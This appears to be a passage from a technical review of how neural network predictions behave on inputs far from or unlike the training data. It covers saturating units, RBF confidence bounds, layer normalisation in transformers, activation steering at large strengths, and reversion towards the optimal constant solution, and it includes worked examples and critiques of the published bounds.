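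Dakhmouche and Gorji (October 2025) proved the exponential convergence mentioned earlier by following the input through the network. Each tanh unit in the first hidden layer receives wx + b. If w is not zero, the magnitude of this sum grows as x moves far from zero, and the unit's output approaches 1 or −1 with an error of at most 2·exp(−2|wx + b|). The second layer therefore receives constants plus exponentially small corrections. Because tanh never magnifies differences between its inputs, the corrections stay exponentially small in every later layer and in the output.

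The main text states the result as convergence when the input "approaches the border of the training domain". The proof in the appendix establishes something weaker, convergence as x goes to plus or minus infinity, at a rate that depends on the weights. The training range plays no part in it. A network with the single hidden unit tanh(0.01x), trained between −1 and 1, shows the difference:

| x | 1 | 10 | 100 | 300 |
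|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(0.01x) | 0.0100 | 0.0997 | 0.762 | 0.995 |

The growth exponent is 1.00 between the edge of the training range and a point ten times as far out, so a test over that range would classify the network as linear. The levelling off appears only at around a hundred times the training range.

The other assumptions are a single input, tanh or sigmoid units in every hidden layer, and a linear final layer. The result extends easily to several inputs, because along a ray each first-layer unit receives t(w·v) + b, which has the same form as before. The logits therefore approach constants in every direction. The rate depends on the smallest non-zero value of |w·v|, which is tiny in some directions, so, as with the confidence of ReLU networks, no single distance guarantees that the logits are close to their limits in all directions.

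One saturating layer is enough to make the logits level off if all information passes through it. For example, a tanh layer turns the eventually linear outputs of earlier ReLU layers into values that approach constants, so the ReLU layers after it also produce outputs that approach constants. A skip connection that carries the input around the tanh layer can restore linear growth.

Dakhmouche and Gorji proposed summing sigmoid networks of different depths to improve extrapolation. In their tests on simple functions, this reduced the mean squared error outside the training range from 1.172 to 0.082 for a sine and from 0.218 to 0.149 for a quadratic, but increased it from 0.0018 to 0.0076 for tanh. On electricity data, the error averaged over three runs fell from 15.0 to 11.5 for the shortest of four extrapolation windows, but only from 12.18 to 12.04 for the longest.

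By their own theorem, each sigmoid network in the sum approaches a constant, so the sum does too. The new design can follow a sine or a quadratic for longer before it levels off, but it has the same growth exponent as the old one. The shrinking advantage on the electricity data is consistent with this, although four windows and three runs are not much evidence.

A constant can also be the correct answer. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolated tanh functions well when the training inputs ran from −100 to 100 and the test inputs from −200 to 200. Since tanh(3) is 0.995, a single-input target is practically constant over 97% of the training range and everywhere outside it, so the network only had to continue a flat line from its training data. Xu and colleagues note that this requires a wide enough training range. Data between −1 and 1 would not include the plateau, because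 tanh(1) is only 0.76.

### Cosine units

A cosine unit also stays between −1 and 1, but a weighted sum of cosine units keeps oscillating along a ray, so its log-log plot has no final slope and the growth exponent is undefined. If the gap between two classes' logits is 5·cos(t), the confidence swings between 0.5 and 0.993 at any distance, and the predicted class changes twice in every cycle. The result of an oddball test at a single point then depends on where in the cycle that point falls.

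Such a network can extrapolate a periodic function if it learns the right frequency, but any error in the frequency causes a phase error that grows with distance. Suppose the target is cos(2πx) and the learned frequency is 1% too high. At x = 1 the network is ahead by 1% of a cycle, which is hard to see in the training error. At x = 50 it is half a cycle ahead and outputs −1 where the target is 1.

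Xu and colleagues trained cosine networks on this target with one or two inputs, again between −100 and 100, and tested them between −200 and 200. A training range of a hundred cycles on each side determines the frequency quite precisely, because a 1% error would put the network a full cycle off at the edge. The networks extrapolated well but were hard to train, so Xu and colleagues left out higher-dimensional targets and reported only models whose average percentage error on the training data was below 100%. The result therefore describes networks that had at least partly learned the function rather than typical training runs.

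Multiplying cosine or sine units together does not produce polynomial growth. The product of two sines is a difference of two cosines,

sin A · sin B = ½cos(A − B) − ½cos(A + B)

so the output gains new frequencies but stays within fixed limits. Chrysos and colleagues describe networks built in this way that represent images as functions from a pixel's position to its colour. Another version uses Gabor filters, which are waves multiplied by a bell-shaped curve, and their contributions fade away from their centres.

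### Radial basis function networks

Radial basis function (RBF) networks come with the strongest guarantee about confidence. Each unit is centred on a training point x_l, and the logit of class k is

f_k(x) = Σ α_kl · exp(−γ|x − x_l|²)

The sum is over all training points. The coefficient α_kl is the weight of point l for class k, and γ sets how quickly a unit's response falls with distance.

The theorem of Hein and colleagues on these networks gives an explicit distance beyond which all classes have nearly equal probabilities. Let r be the distance from the input to the nearest training point. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their coefficients over all training points, and call the largest of these sums α. Every unit's response is at most exp(−γr²), so no gap between two logits can exceed

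α · exp(−γr²)

With K classes, gaps of at most ln(1 + Kε) keep every probability within ε of 1/K. Solving for the distance gives the condition

r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(α / ln(1 + Kε))

For 10 classes, a tolerance ε of 0.01, γ = 1 and α = 10, the inner logarithm is ln(1.1) = 0.0953. Dividing 10 by this gives 104.9. The logarithm of 104.9 is 4.65, and the square root of 4.65 is about 2.16. All ten probabilities therefore lie between 0.09 and 0.11 at any input at least 2.16 away from every training point.

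| Change to the example | Sufficient distance |
|---|---|
| None | 2.16 |
| Tolerance of 0.001 instead of 0.01 | 2.63 |
| α of 10,000 instead of 10 | 3.40 |
| γ of 0.01 instead of 1 | 21.6 |

The coefficients have little effect on the boundary's distance because they enter through a logarithm. Making them a thousand times larger moves the boundary only from 2.16 to 3.40. This is useful for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, whose logits can keep growing as long as training continues. The width of the units has a much larger effect, since the distance is proportional to 1/√γ.

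The theorem measures distance from the nearest training point, not from the origin, so it also covers gaps in the middle of the data, where neither the ReLU theorem nor the argument for tanh applies. The theorem assumes that the logits have no constant terms. If each class had its own constant, the probabilities would approach values set by those constants, as with the bump in the hand-made network.

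The same bound restricts the network on ordinary test inputs. With γ = 1 and α = 10, an input at a distance of 1 from the nearest training point can have a gap of at most 3.7, which limits confidence to 0.82 with ten classes. At a distance of 2, confidence is limited to 0.12. The units must therefore be wide enough to reach new examples of the known classes, but widening them moves the region of guaranteed uncertainty further out. This compromise is difficult for photographs, because shifting an image by a few pixels can move it a considerable distance from the original without changing what it shows. Hein and colleagues described obtaining a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks as "a very important open problem".

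## Networks with layer normalisation, including transformers

Layer normalisation keeps a deep network's logits within fixed limits however far the input moves, provided that no connection bypasses it. This guarantee is weaker than the one radial basis functions give, because the limits can be wide enough to allow a confidence of almost 1 far from the training data.

### The length of a normalised vector

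A normalisation layer takes the d numbers that the network has computed for one input, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. For example, it turns 7, 5, 3 and 1 into 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Multiplying the original numbers by a thousand would not change the result.

The normalised numbers have mean 0 and variance 1, so their squares average 1 and add up to d. They therefore form a vector of length √d, which is 2 in this example. (Software adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the vector slightly shorter.) All later layers depend on the input only through a vector of at most this length, and a continuous function is bounded on such vectors. So a network with fixed weights has bounded logits if its whole signal passes through a normalisation layer.

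Suppose the normalisation layer comes right after the first multiplication by weights. Along a ray in direction v, it receives t·Wv + b, where W holds the weights and b the biases. As t grows, the biases matter less, and the normalised vector approaches the one that Wv alone would give. The logits therefore approach constants, usually with an error that shrinks like 1/t, which is much slower than the exponential convergence of tanh networks.

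Most networks also multiply each normalised number by a learned gain and add a learned bias. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) proves that the length is then at most √d times the largest gain, plus the length of the bias vector. RMS normalisation, a common variant, skips the subtraction of the mean and gives the same factor of √d. Batch normalisation, common in image classifiers, gives no such bound because after training it subtracts and divides by fixed numbers saved from the training data. A ReLU network that uses it is therefore still piecewise affine.

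### Very wide networks with and without normalisation

The √d argument applies to a network with fixed weights and does not limit the weights that training produces in the later layers. Ziomek and colleagues addressed this with the neural tangent kernel, which describes infinitely wide networks after training with squared loss.

They first proved that for fully connected networks without normalisation, some finite training set makes the expected output (the average over random initialisations) unbounded. A single training point x₁ with a non-zero target y₁ is enough. The trained output is then

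f(x) = y₁ · K(x, x₁) / K(x₁, x₁)

and K(tx₁, x₁) grows without limit as t increases, linearly for ReLU units and faster for units that square their input. The result doesn't cover tanh and sigmoid units, which level off anyway.

The proof is stated for any training set in which every pair of inputs has a positive dot product and at least one target is non-zero, which is slightly too general. With the one-dimensional inputs 1, 2 and 3, the output's slopes far to the left and far to the right are two weighted sums of the same three kernel weights. Some non-zero choice of weights makes both sums zero, so some non-zero targets give a bounded output. Such targets are exceptional, and the theorem needs only one training set that gives an unbounded output.

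Ziomek and colleagues remark that the condition on dot products rarely holds in very high dimensions, where most pairs of inputs are nearly perpendicular. This is true of random data centred on the origin, but raw images have no negative pixel values, so any two that are both bright at some pixel have a positive dot product.

Their main theorem, by contrast, is that if a fully connected network has at least one normalisation layer anywhere, its expected output stays bounded over all inputs, whatever the training set. The theorem covers ReLU and smooth alternatives such as GELU and Swish.

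K(x, x) is the sum of the squared sensitivities of the output at x to each parameter. The sensitivity to a first-layer weight is proportional to the input coordinate that the weight multiplies, so in a ReLU network it grows like t along a ray. A normalisation layer divides this sensitivity by a standard deviation that also grows like t, which cancels the growth. Parameters after the normalisation layer multiply only numbers of bounded size, so K(x, x) stays below some constant C for every input.

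If the normalisation comes directly after the first linear layer, the kernel depends on its two inputs only through the angle between them, measured after adding an extra coordinate for the biases. For a network with one input, a training point at 1 and an extra coordinate of 1, the cosine of that angle is

(t + 1) / √(2(t² + 1))

The similarity is 0.774 at t = 10 and 0.714 at t = 100, and it approaches 0.707 as t grows. The similarity to each training point converges in this way, so the trained output converges too. This version of the theorem allows any of the usual layers after the normalisation, including convolutions and attention.

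### How large the bounded output can be

The kernel also limits the size of the output. List the sensitivities of the output at x to all the parameters as a vector ψ(x), so that K(x, x′) is the dot product of ψ(x) and ψ(x′). The trained output is a weighted sum of similarities, so it equals w·ψ(x), where

w = a₁ψ(x₁) + … + aₙψ(xₙ)

for n training points. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the training kernel K(X,X). Then

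|w|² = yᵀK(X,X)⁻¹y ≤ |y|²/λ ≤ n · max|y|² / λ

The length of ψ(x) is the square root of K(x, x), so it is at most √C. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, which gives

|f(x)| ≤ max|y| · √(Cn/λ)

With C = 4, n = 100, λ = 0.01 and labels up to 1, the bound is 200. A trained network's outputs would normally be far smaller, so the bound is loose. It can't be tight for large data sets, because λ is never larger than C, which makes the bound at least √n times the largest label. For 60,000 training images, √n is about 245. The same bound applies to the gap between two logits if the targets are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and a gap of 20 already means near certainty.

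Ziomek and colleagues give a different expression, n·√(C·max|y|/λ), which cannot be right for all labels. Multiplying every label by 100 multiplies the trained output by 100 but their expression by only 10. The error comes partly from a step in the proof that bounds the length of the label vector by √(n·max|y|) instead of √n·max|y|. The table compares the two expressions for C = 4, n = 100 and λ = 0.01.

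| Largest label | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound derived above | 200 | 20,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Printed expression | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |

The printed expression is a valid but looser bound as long as no label exceeds n. If a label does exceed n, the bound can fail. For example, with C = λ = 1 and a single training point whose target is 100, the expression gives 10, but the network outputs 100 at that point. This does not affect the theorem's qualitative conclusion that some finite bound exists for every training set.

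### A normalised network that imitates an unnormalised one

Ziomek and colleagues also showed that the bound depends on how the network was trained. Their counterexample inserts a normalisation layer that has almost no effect on familiar inputs. In the simplest version, the network has computed a number z, and a new layer outputs four numbers:

1/ε, z, −z, −1/ε

Their mean is 0. If ε is tiny, the two constants are so much larger than z that they determine the standard deviation almost alone. The normalisation then divides z by a nearly fixed number, and the next layer can multiply by that number to recover z. The exact result is

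z / √(1 + ε²z²)

| ε | z = 1 | z = 100 | z = 10,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 9.95 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 1.000 | 99.5 | 995 | 1,000 |
| 0.00001 | 1.000 | 100.0 | 9,950 | 100,000 |

Each of these networks has a bounded output. But all three fit training data between −1 and 1 almost equally well, and making ε smaller raises the limit as far as one likes. The supremum in the proposition runs over the weights as well as the inputs, which is why it is infinite. (The proof sketch describes the imitation as exact for every input, which the √d bound rules out. The full construction is approximate and works up to a distance set by ε.)

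Very wide networks trained by gradient descent from ordinary random weights don't reach such solutions, because each weight moves only slightly. For other networks, a growth exponent measured over a limited range may not hold farther out. Between z = 1 and z = 100, the constructed network with ε = 0.001 has a growth exponent of 1.00, as tanh(0.01x) had near its training range.

### Tests on curves, proteins and faces

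To test the theory on networks of ordinary size, Ziomek and colleagues fitted a sine, a straight line and a quadratic with ReLU networks of two hidden layers, each 128 units wide. They placed normalisation before both hidden layers, before only one, or nowhere, and repeated each fit with five random seeds. Outside the training range, the networks without normalisation continued in a straight line, while all the others soon levelled off. The position of the normalisation made little difference. Levelling off was wrong for the line and the quadratic, which keep growing.

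They also computed the kernel of the untrained networks for pairs of inputs between −25 and 25. Without normalisation, the kernel's values kept rising with the size of the inputs and were orders of magnitude larger than with normalisation, where they quickly reached an upper limit.

A more practical test used 45,730 protein structures, each described by nine physical and chemical features. The networks had to predict structural similarity, measured from the distances between atoms. Ziomek and colleagues trained them on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested them on larger ones. The table gives R-squared averaged over ten seeds and includes XGBoost, a decision-tree method, for comparison.

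| | Normalisation in both layers | First layer only | Second layer only | No normalisation | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller proteins | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Larger proteins | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

The networks without normalisation made more extreme predictions for the larger proteins, and their errors rose fastest with surface area. This fits the theory, but boundedness can't explain the whole improvement, because XGBoost's decision trees are also constant beyond their training data and XGBoost did worst. Normalisation may also have changed what the networks learned within the training range in a way that suited larger proteins.

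In another experiment, networks estimated people's ages from photographs. They were trained on faces labelled White, Black, Asian or Indian in the data set and tested on faces from the remaining category, "Others". Over 250 seeds, R-squared on the unseen category averaged 0.47 with normalisation before only the first hidden layer and 0.42 with normalisation before both. Normalisation before only the second did worse than before only the first, but clearly better than none. The experiment measured accuracy on a new population, not growth along a ray.

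### Growth through skip connections

A transformer keeps one vector for each position in its input, such as each word or piece of a word (a token). The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned representation. Each block computes an update from the vectors and adds it to their old values, which a skip connection carries forward unchanged. In most language models, the blocks normalise only the copy of the vectors they use in their calculations, not the vectors carried forward.

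Naim and colleagues write the vector after the last block as the original embedding plus every block's contribution. The embedding in this sum is not normalised, so it can grow without limit, but the other terms are bounded because each block computes its contribution from normalised vectors. This is true even of SwiGLU blocks, whose outputs would otherwise grow quadratically.

The function x + 5x/√(x² + 1) is a one-dimensional model of this arrangement. The first term bypasses the normalisation, and the second is a normalised contribution that never exceeds 5. The function's value is 15.0 at x = 10, 105 at x = 100 and 1,005 at x = 1,000. Its growth exponent rises from 0.85 between x = 10 and x = 100 to 0.98 between x = 100 and x = 1,000. The logits of a transformer without further normalisation would likewise grow linearly as its embeddings are scaled up, unless the slope is zero.

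The theorem of Ziomek and colleagues for fully connected networks doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the whole signal passes through the normalisation layer. One normalisation layer anywhere in the network is enough for the theorem's result only if no path bypasses it.

### Final normalisation and the size of the logits

Standard transformers close that path by normalising the vector once more after the last block. They then compute each token's logit as the dot product of the normalised vector with that token's output weights. The normalised vector has length √d, so no logit can exceed

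√d × the length of the token's output weights

in size. For a model of width d = 4,096 and output weights of length 1, the limit is 64.

This calculation must also include the gain and the subtraction of the mean. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes how to fold both into the output weights without changing any logit, by multiplying each weight by the corresponding gain and then subtracting the mean of the results. The calculation should use the length of these effective weights. If the normalisation also adds a bias, as in GPT-2, each logit contains an additional constant. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) gives this constant as the dot product of the token's output weights with the bias vector, so it varies by token but does not depend on the input.

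Final normalisation removes the effect of distance, but the output weights determine how confident the model can become. If the logits are limited to a size of 64, confidence can be almost 100%. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and equal logits for all the tokens except the top one, a confidence of 99.9% requires a gap of 17.7. The gap is that large if the cosine of the angle between the normalised vector and the top token's weights is 0.28 and the other logits are 0. If the output weights had a length of only 0.1, every logit would lie between −6.4 and 6.4, and confidence could not exceed 88%.

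Some models limit the logits directly. Gemma 2, a language model from Google, replaces each final logit z with 30·tanh(z/30), as *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) describes. This cap hardly changes a logit of 10, which becomes 9.6, but it reduces logits of 64 and 50 to 29.2 and 27.9, shrinking the gap from 14 to 1.2. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, with these logits, the confidence would fall from 0.999999 to 0.78. A capped model can still give one token almost all the probability when that token's logit is near 30 and the rest are near 0.

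The same work measured logits while training a language model of about a billion parameters without the cap. Some training methods produced larger raw logits than others, but subtracting the mean logit made their sizes comparable. Most of the difference was therefore a shift shared by all tokens' logits, which does not change the probabilities.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) removed layer normalisation from GPT-2 models up to the largest, GPT-2 XL. A transformer loses the √d bound if it has no final normalisation layer or other limit on the vector's length. Dynamic Tanh, a replacement for normalisation, can preserve the bound. It applies a scaled tanh to each of the vector's d numbers separately, so each lies between −1 and 1, and the vector's length is at most √d before any gain or bias. *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers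 Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) notes that Dynamic Tanh performs competitively in several kinds of transformer. Ziomek and colleagues suspect that it works well because it levels off as normalisation does.

### Language models under extreme activations

A written prompt cannot be scaled up like a numeric input, because a language model accepts only tokens from a fixed vocabulary. However, researchers can move the vectors inside the model as far as they like. Activation steering shifts these vectors to change the model's behaviour. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) studies what happens as the shift becomes very large.

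They chose a concept, such as "evil" or "joy", and had a language model write 500 texts that expressed it. The steering vector v is the average internal vector for these texts minus the average for 500 other texts. They then added αv to the vectors at every position of a new prompt, usually in a middle layer. As the strength α increases, each vector moves in a straight line in the direction of v.

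Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as α grows, the logits approach fixed values, the dot products of the output weights with the normalised v. The blocks after the steered layer can add only bounded contributions, so αv eventually outweighs both these and the prompt, and the final normalisation removes the factor α. The limit is therefore the same for every prompt. With large negative α, the logits approach the corresponding limit for −v.

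They also analysed a simplified model without normalisation, whose logits are linear in α. As α grows, the probability concentrates entirely on the tokens whose logits have the largest slope, as it does in a ReLU classifier along a ray. In a real transformer, the gaps between logits stop growing and the probabilities settle at fixed values, although a few tokens may receive most of the probability.

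Experiments on eleven language models were consistent with this. The researchers measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text, and in every model it rose on both sides of α = 0 and then levelled off. This is indirect evidence that the gaps between logits did not keep growing linearly, because when a wrong token has by far the largest logit, the cross-entropy is roughly the gap between that logit and the correct token's.

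The limit also predicts which tokens should become likely. At α = 200, the ten most probable next tokens included "horrifying", "destruction" and "terror" for the concept "evil", and "algebra", "infinite" and "geometric" for "math". The model's output can therefore be related to the steering direction but unrelated to the prompt. Sometimes the most probable token was a punctuation mark, and the text degenerated.

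A steering strength of α = 200 might be many times the length of the original vectors in one model and modest in another. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that internal vectors became longer from layer to layer, and that the vector at the first position could be disproportionately long in Llama and Qwen models. A test of growth should therefore report the distance relative to the length of the unsteered vectors.

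### Transformers with numbers as inputs

Some transformers take numbers instead of words, so their inputs can move along a ray. Naim and colleagues trained such models, with 12 layers and a width of 256, to predict g(x) from example pairs (x₁, g(x₁)), (x₂, g(x₂)) and so on, followed by a new x. In training, g was a polynomial, and all coefficients and inputs lay between −1 and 1.

The models were very accurate in that range. As x moved beyond it, the predictions levelled off at what Naim and colleagues call boundary values, regardless of the polynomial or the examples. They proved that final normalisation bounds the predictions, but noted that this alone doesn't show that the predictions converge. For convergence, they offer a separate analysis of attention, in which the examples matter less as x grows.

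The argument for steered language models gives the limits more directly. The model represents x by multiplying it by a learned vector e. When x is large in magnitude, this term outweighs everything the blocks add, so the normalised vector approaches the normalised e if x is positive, or the normalised −e if x is negative, regardless of the examples.

A test with ten inputs per example fits this explanation. The targets came from random ReLU networks without biases, so the correct answer grew linearly along every ray. Naim and colleagues moved the new input outwards along each of the ten axes in both directions. The predictions settled at finite values that differed by axis and sign, as expected if each axis has its own learned vector.

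They also tested networks without final normalisation. In the next test, they drew the coefficients of linear functions from a range up to σ times as wide as in training, but kept the inputs between −1 and 1. The table gives the mean squared error.

| | σ = 1 | σ = 3 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With final normalisation | 0.000009 | 0.62 | 27.06 |
| Final normalisation removed after training | 434 | 1,676 | 1,558 |
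| Trained without final normalisation | 0.000004 | 0.63 | 35.98 |

Both trained versions did only moderately better than always answering 0, which would give an error of about 44 at σ = 10. Removing the layer after training made the error far larger because the output weights had adapted to normalised vectors. Naim and colleagues conclude that final normalisation was not hiding a correct internal solution.

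The skip connections help explain why training without final normalisation made so little difference. The model predicts at the position of the new x, where the skip connection carries only x. The example values g(x₁), g(x₂) and so on are at other positions and can affect the prediction only through attention, which works with normalised vectors. Even without final normalisation, these values can therefore change the prediction only by a bounded amount, however large they become.

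If the test had scaled x instead, the model trained without final normalisation would eventually have produced a straight line. Its slope would have been the dot product of e with the output weights, which is the same for every list of examples. Even for linear targets, the slope would therefore have been unrelated to the target function.

With wider training data, large errors began at larger σ. A model trained on inputs and coefficients between −10 and 10 had an error of 0.49 at σ = 10, compared with 27.06 for the original model. At σ = 1, however, its error was 0.13, thousands of times the original model's.

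## Image and text classifiers on corrupted and unfamiliar data

A sketch of a dog is unfamiliar to a classifier trained on photographs, but its pixel values are in the usual range, so it is not far out along a ray. Kang and colleagues (ICLR 2024) found that predictions on such inputs tend to move towards a constant, even in networks without layer normalisation, whose logits have no fixed limit. The constant was usually close to the optimal constant solution (OCS), which is the output that minimises the training loss when every input gets the same output.

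### The best answer that ignores the input

For training labels y_1, …, y_N, the OCS is the output c that makes the total loss

ℓ(c, y_1) + … + ℓ(c, y_N)

as small as possible. It depends on the loss ℓ and the labels, but not on the network.

| Loss | What the network outputs | OCS |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | One logit per class | Each class's share of the training labels |
| Squared error | One number per target | The average of each target |
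| Gaussian negative log-likelihood | The mean μ and standard deviation σ of a bell curve | The mean and standard deviation of the training labels |

With ten equally common classes, a classifier that reverts to the OCS gives each class a probability of 10%. If 95% of the training examples belonged to one class, the OCS would give that class a probability of 95% for any input, however unfamiliar. The OCS determines the differences between the logits but not their absolute values.

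The Gaussian loss for a label y is ln σ² + (y − μ)²/σ². Its first term penalises a wide curve, and its second penalises a narrow curve that misses the label. A constant prediction strikes the best balance when its curve is as wide as the spread of the labels. (The formula that Kang and colleagues print for the best σ lacks a square root and gives the variance instead.)

### Predictions on shifted data

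Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight data sets and tested them on related data that looked different:

| Training data | Shifted data | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Corrupted images | ResNet20 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Artistic renditions, sketches | ResNet50 |
| Product pictures of furniture | Photographs, clip art and art | ResNet50 |
| 17 classes of living things | New subclasses of the same classes | ResNet18 |
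| 26 classes of non-living things | New subclasses of the same classes | ResNet18 |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users | DistilBERT, a small language model |
| Skin images | Patients from other countries | ResNet34 |
| Faces labelled with ages | Blurred faces | VGG-style network |

The skin and face networks used the Gaussian loss. The others used either cross-entropy for classification or squared error for reward prediction, which is described below.

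Kang and colleagues measured the shift with the OOD score described earlier, which ranges from 0.5 to 1. For images, they distinguished the two data sets using a linear classifier on features from a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet.

For reward prediction, the distance to the OCS was the squared difference. For the other two losses, it was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. With ten equally common classes, a prediction with a confidence of 0.99 and the remaining probability spread evenly over the other classes is at a distance of 2.22 from the OCS. The distance falls to 0.51 at a confidence of 0.5 and to 0 at a confidence of 0.1.

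This distance generally fell as the OOD score rose, for all three losses and for both images and text. Kang and colleagues also plotted average predictions for rotated images of the digit 6 and noisy images of cars. These averages also moved towards the OCS, but they are weaker evidence, because two fully confident predictions of different classes average to 50% for each. The researchers avoided this problem with the distance by calculating it for each input before averaging.

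The text result needs some caution. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews by other users that the network misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar data, so this selection alone could have moved the predictions closer to the OCS.

The OOD score can also be high for data that the network handles well. A test set containing only white cats would be easy to distinguish from a varied training set, even if that training set included many white cats. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that distances to the OCS are comparable only between data sets with a similar mix of labels.

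### Why the predicted variance matters

When all classes are equally common, logits of 0 give the OCS. The classification results could therefore mean only that a network's logits shrink towards zero on unfamiliar inputs.

The Gaussian loss allows a test of this explanation. If the outputs simply shrank, the predicted standard deviation would fall, and the network would appear more certain. Kang and colleagues trained networks with this loss on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found instead that the predicted variance rose as the images became more distorted. For equal numbers of the digits 0 to 9, the OCS has a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 2.87, so the prediction for a heavily rotated 6 should drift from a narrow curve around 6 to a wide one around 4.5.

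The argument depends on what the network outputs. Many such networks output the logarithm of the standard deviation, so an output that shrinks to 0 gives a standard deviation of 1. Shrinking alone could explain a rise from 0.1 to 1, but not a rise to 2.87. The predictions' approach to the OCS is therefore stronger evidence than the increase in their variance.

### How the biases take over

Each layer multiplies the features it receives, φ, by its weight matrix W and adds its biases b. After training, W strongly amplifies a few directions, and the features of familiar inputs mostly lie along them. The features of an unfamiliar input point partly in other directions, so Wφ is smaller and b makes up more of the sum. If this happens in layer after layer, the output is close to what the biases alone would produce.

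For example, suppose a last layer has two features and two classes, A and B. The logit gap between A and B is 10φ₁ + 0.405, and 60% of the training examples belong to class A. When φ₁ is zero, the bias of 0.405 gives class A a probability of 60%, which is the OCS.

| Features (φ₁, φ₂) | Length | Logit gap | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), familiar | 1 | 10.405 | 0.99997 |
| (0.1, 0.995), unfamiliar | 1 | 1.405 | 0.80 |
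| (0, 1), entirely unfamiliar | 1 | 0.405 | 0.60 |
| (1, 9.95), unfamiliar and ten times as long | 10 | 10.405 | 0.99997 |

The first three feature vectors have the same length, and the probability falls only because their direction changes.

Kang and colleagues looked for this pattern in a four-layer network given rotated digits and a ResNet20 given noisy CIFAR-10 images. At several layers, they compared the average squared length of Wφ on distorted and undistorted images. In the later layers, this average fell steadily as the distortion increased. The share of the features lying along the directions that W amplifies most also fell.

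They then replaced Wφ with zero at a late layer, so that only the biases from that point on determined the output. The output closely matched the OCS for both classification and reward prediction. This shows that the biases encode something close to the OCS, but not that they cause the reversion to it. A more direct test would be to change a trained network's biases and check whether its predictions on unfamiliar inputs change to match.

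A ResNet50 given ImageNet sketches and renditions showed the same trends, as did smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither. Layer normalisation restores the vector to its usual length, but this may not undo the effect of the shrinking if the layer adds its biases before normalising. The operation then rescales the sum Wφ + b, which is nearly the same for every input when Wφ is small compared with b.

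*Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) had already described part of this pattern. It reported that the features of OOD inputs gather near a single point, and used the distance from that point to detect such inputs.

### What the theorem adds

Kang and colleagues also analysed a simplified case, two-class ReLU networks without biases whose inputs have length at most 1. They assumed training with infinitesimally small steps and the loss exp(−y·f(x)), where the label y is 1 or −1. Earlier work had shown that such training favours small weights and that, in deep networks, small weights concentrate in few directions.

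According to the theorem, each layer has one special direction. If the features of the unfamiliar inputs have an average component of at most ε along it, the average size of the output is at most about

C₀ · (ε + C₂^(−1/L) · √((L + 1)/L))

where L is the number of layers and C₀ and C₂ are constants. Kang and colleagues interpret this as a collapse of the output when features miss the special direction.

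For deep networks, however, the bound does not establish a collapse. The second term inside the brackets approaches 1 as L grows, so the bound approaches C₀·(ε + 1). The theorem also assumes that no layer lengthens a vector by more than a factor of C₀^(1/L). That assumption alone keeps the output at or below C₀ for any input of length at most 1, so the bound adds no further restriction in the deep limit.

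The proof also treats each layer as if nearly all its total squared weight lay in one direction. But the inequality it derives is weaker, and for very deep networks it allows about half of that weight to lie in other directions. The evidence for the mechanism therefore has to come from the measurements.

A separate result shows that when a network's only bias is in the last layer, training makes that bias proportional to the sum of the labels of the training points nearest the decision boundary. This agrees with the OCS if those points have the same mix of classes as the whole training set, but the proof does not guarantee that they do.

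### Inputs that moved predictions away from the OCS

Kang and colleagues found two exceptions. The first was MNIST digits altered with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in whichever direction increases the network's error. The altered digits had a higher OOD score than ordinary ones, but the network's predictions for them were further from the OCS. Their features were also longer than usual at every layer measured. They suggest that the search for harmful changes pushes the features towards the directions that the weights amplify.

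The other exception was the network that estimated ages from faces. Its predictions approached the OCS when the researchers blurred the images, but moved away from it when they added impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with extreme values. Feature length in one layer of the network fell with blur and rose with noise, and the network predicted higher ages for noisier faces. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, noise would have added more of a familiar feature and blur would have removed it.

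The length of the input vector may also have contributed. If pixel values average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the software subtracts the average, turning a fifth of the pixels black or white makes the vector about 26% longer, while blur makes it shorter. But this can't be the whole explanation, because noise normally lengthens CIFAR-10 image vectors too, and their features shrank.

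Both exceptions fit the proposed mechanism, since the predictions moved away from the OCS where the features grew. They also limit its practical value, because without measuring the features it is hard to predict whether a new distortion will act like blur or like impulse noise.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

Because the OCS depends on the loss, a designer can choose a loss whose OCS leads to a cautious action. Kang and colleagues tested this on a classification task that lets the network abstain. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer −4 and abstaining 0. The network learns to predict the reward of each option, using squared error, and the system picks the option with the highest prediction.

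With ten equally common classes, any given class is correct for a tenth of the training images. Its average reward is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

The average reward for abstaining is 0. A network that has fully reverted to the OCS predicts these averages, so the system abstains.

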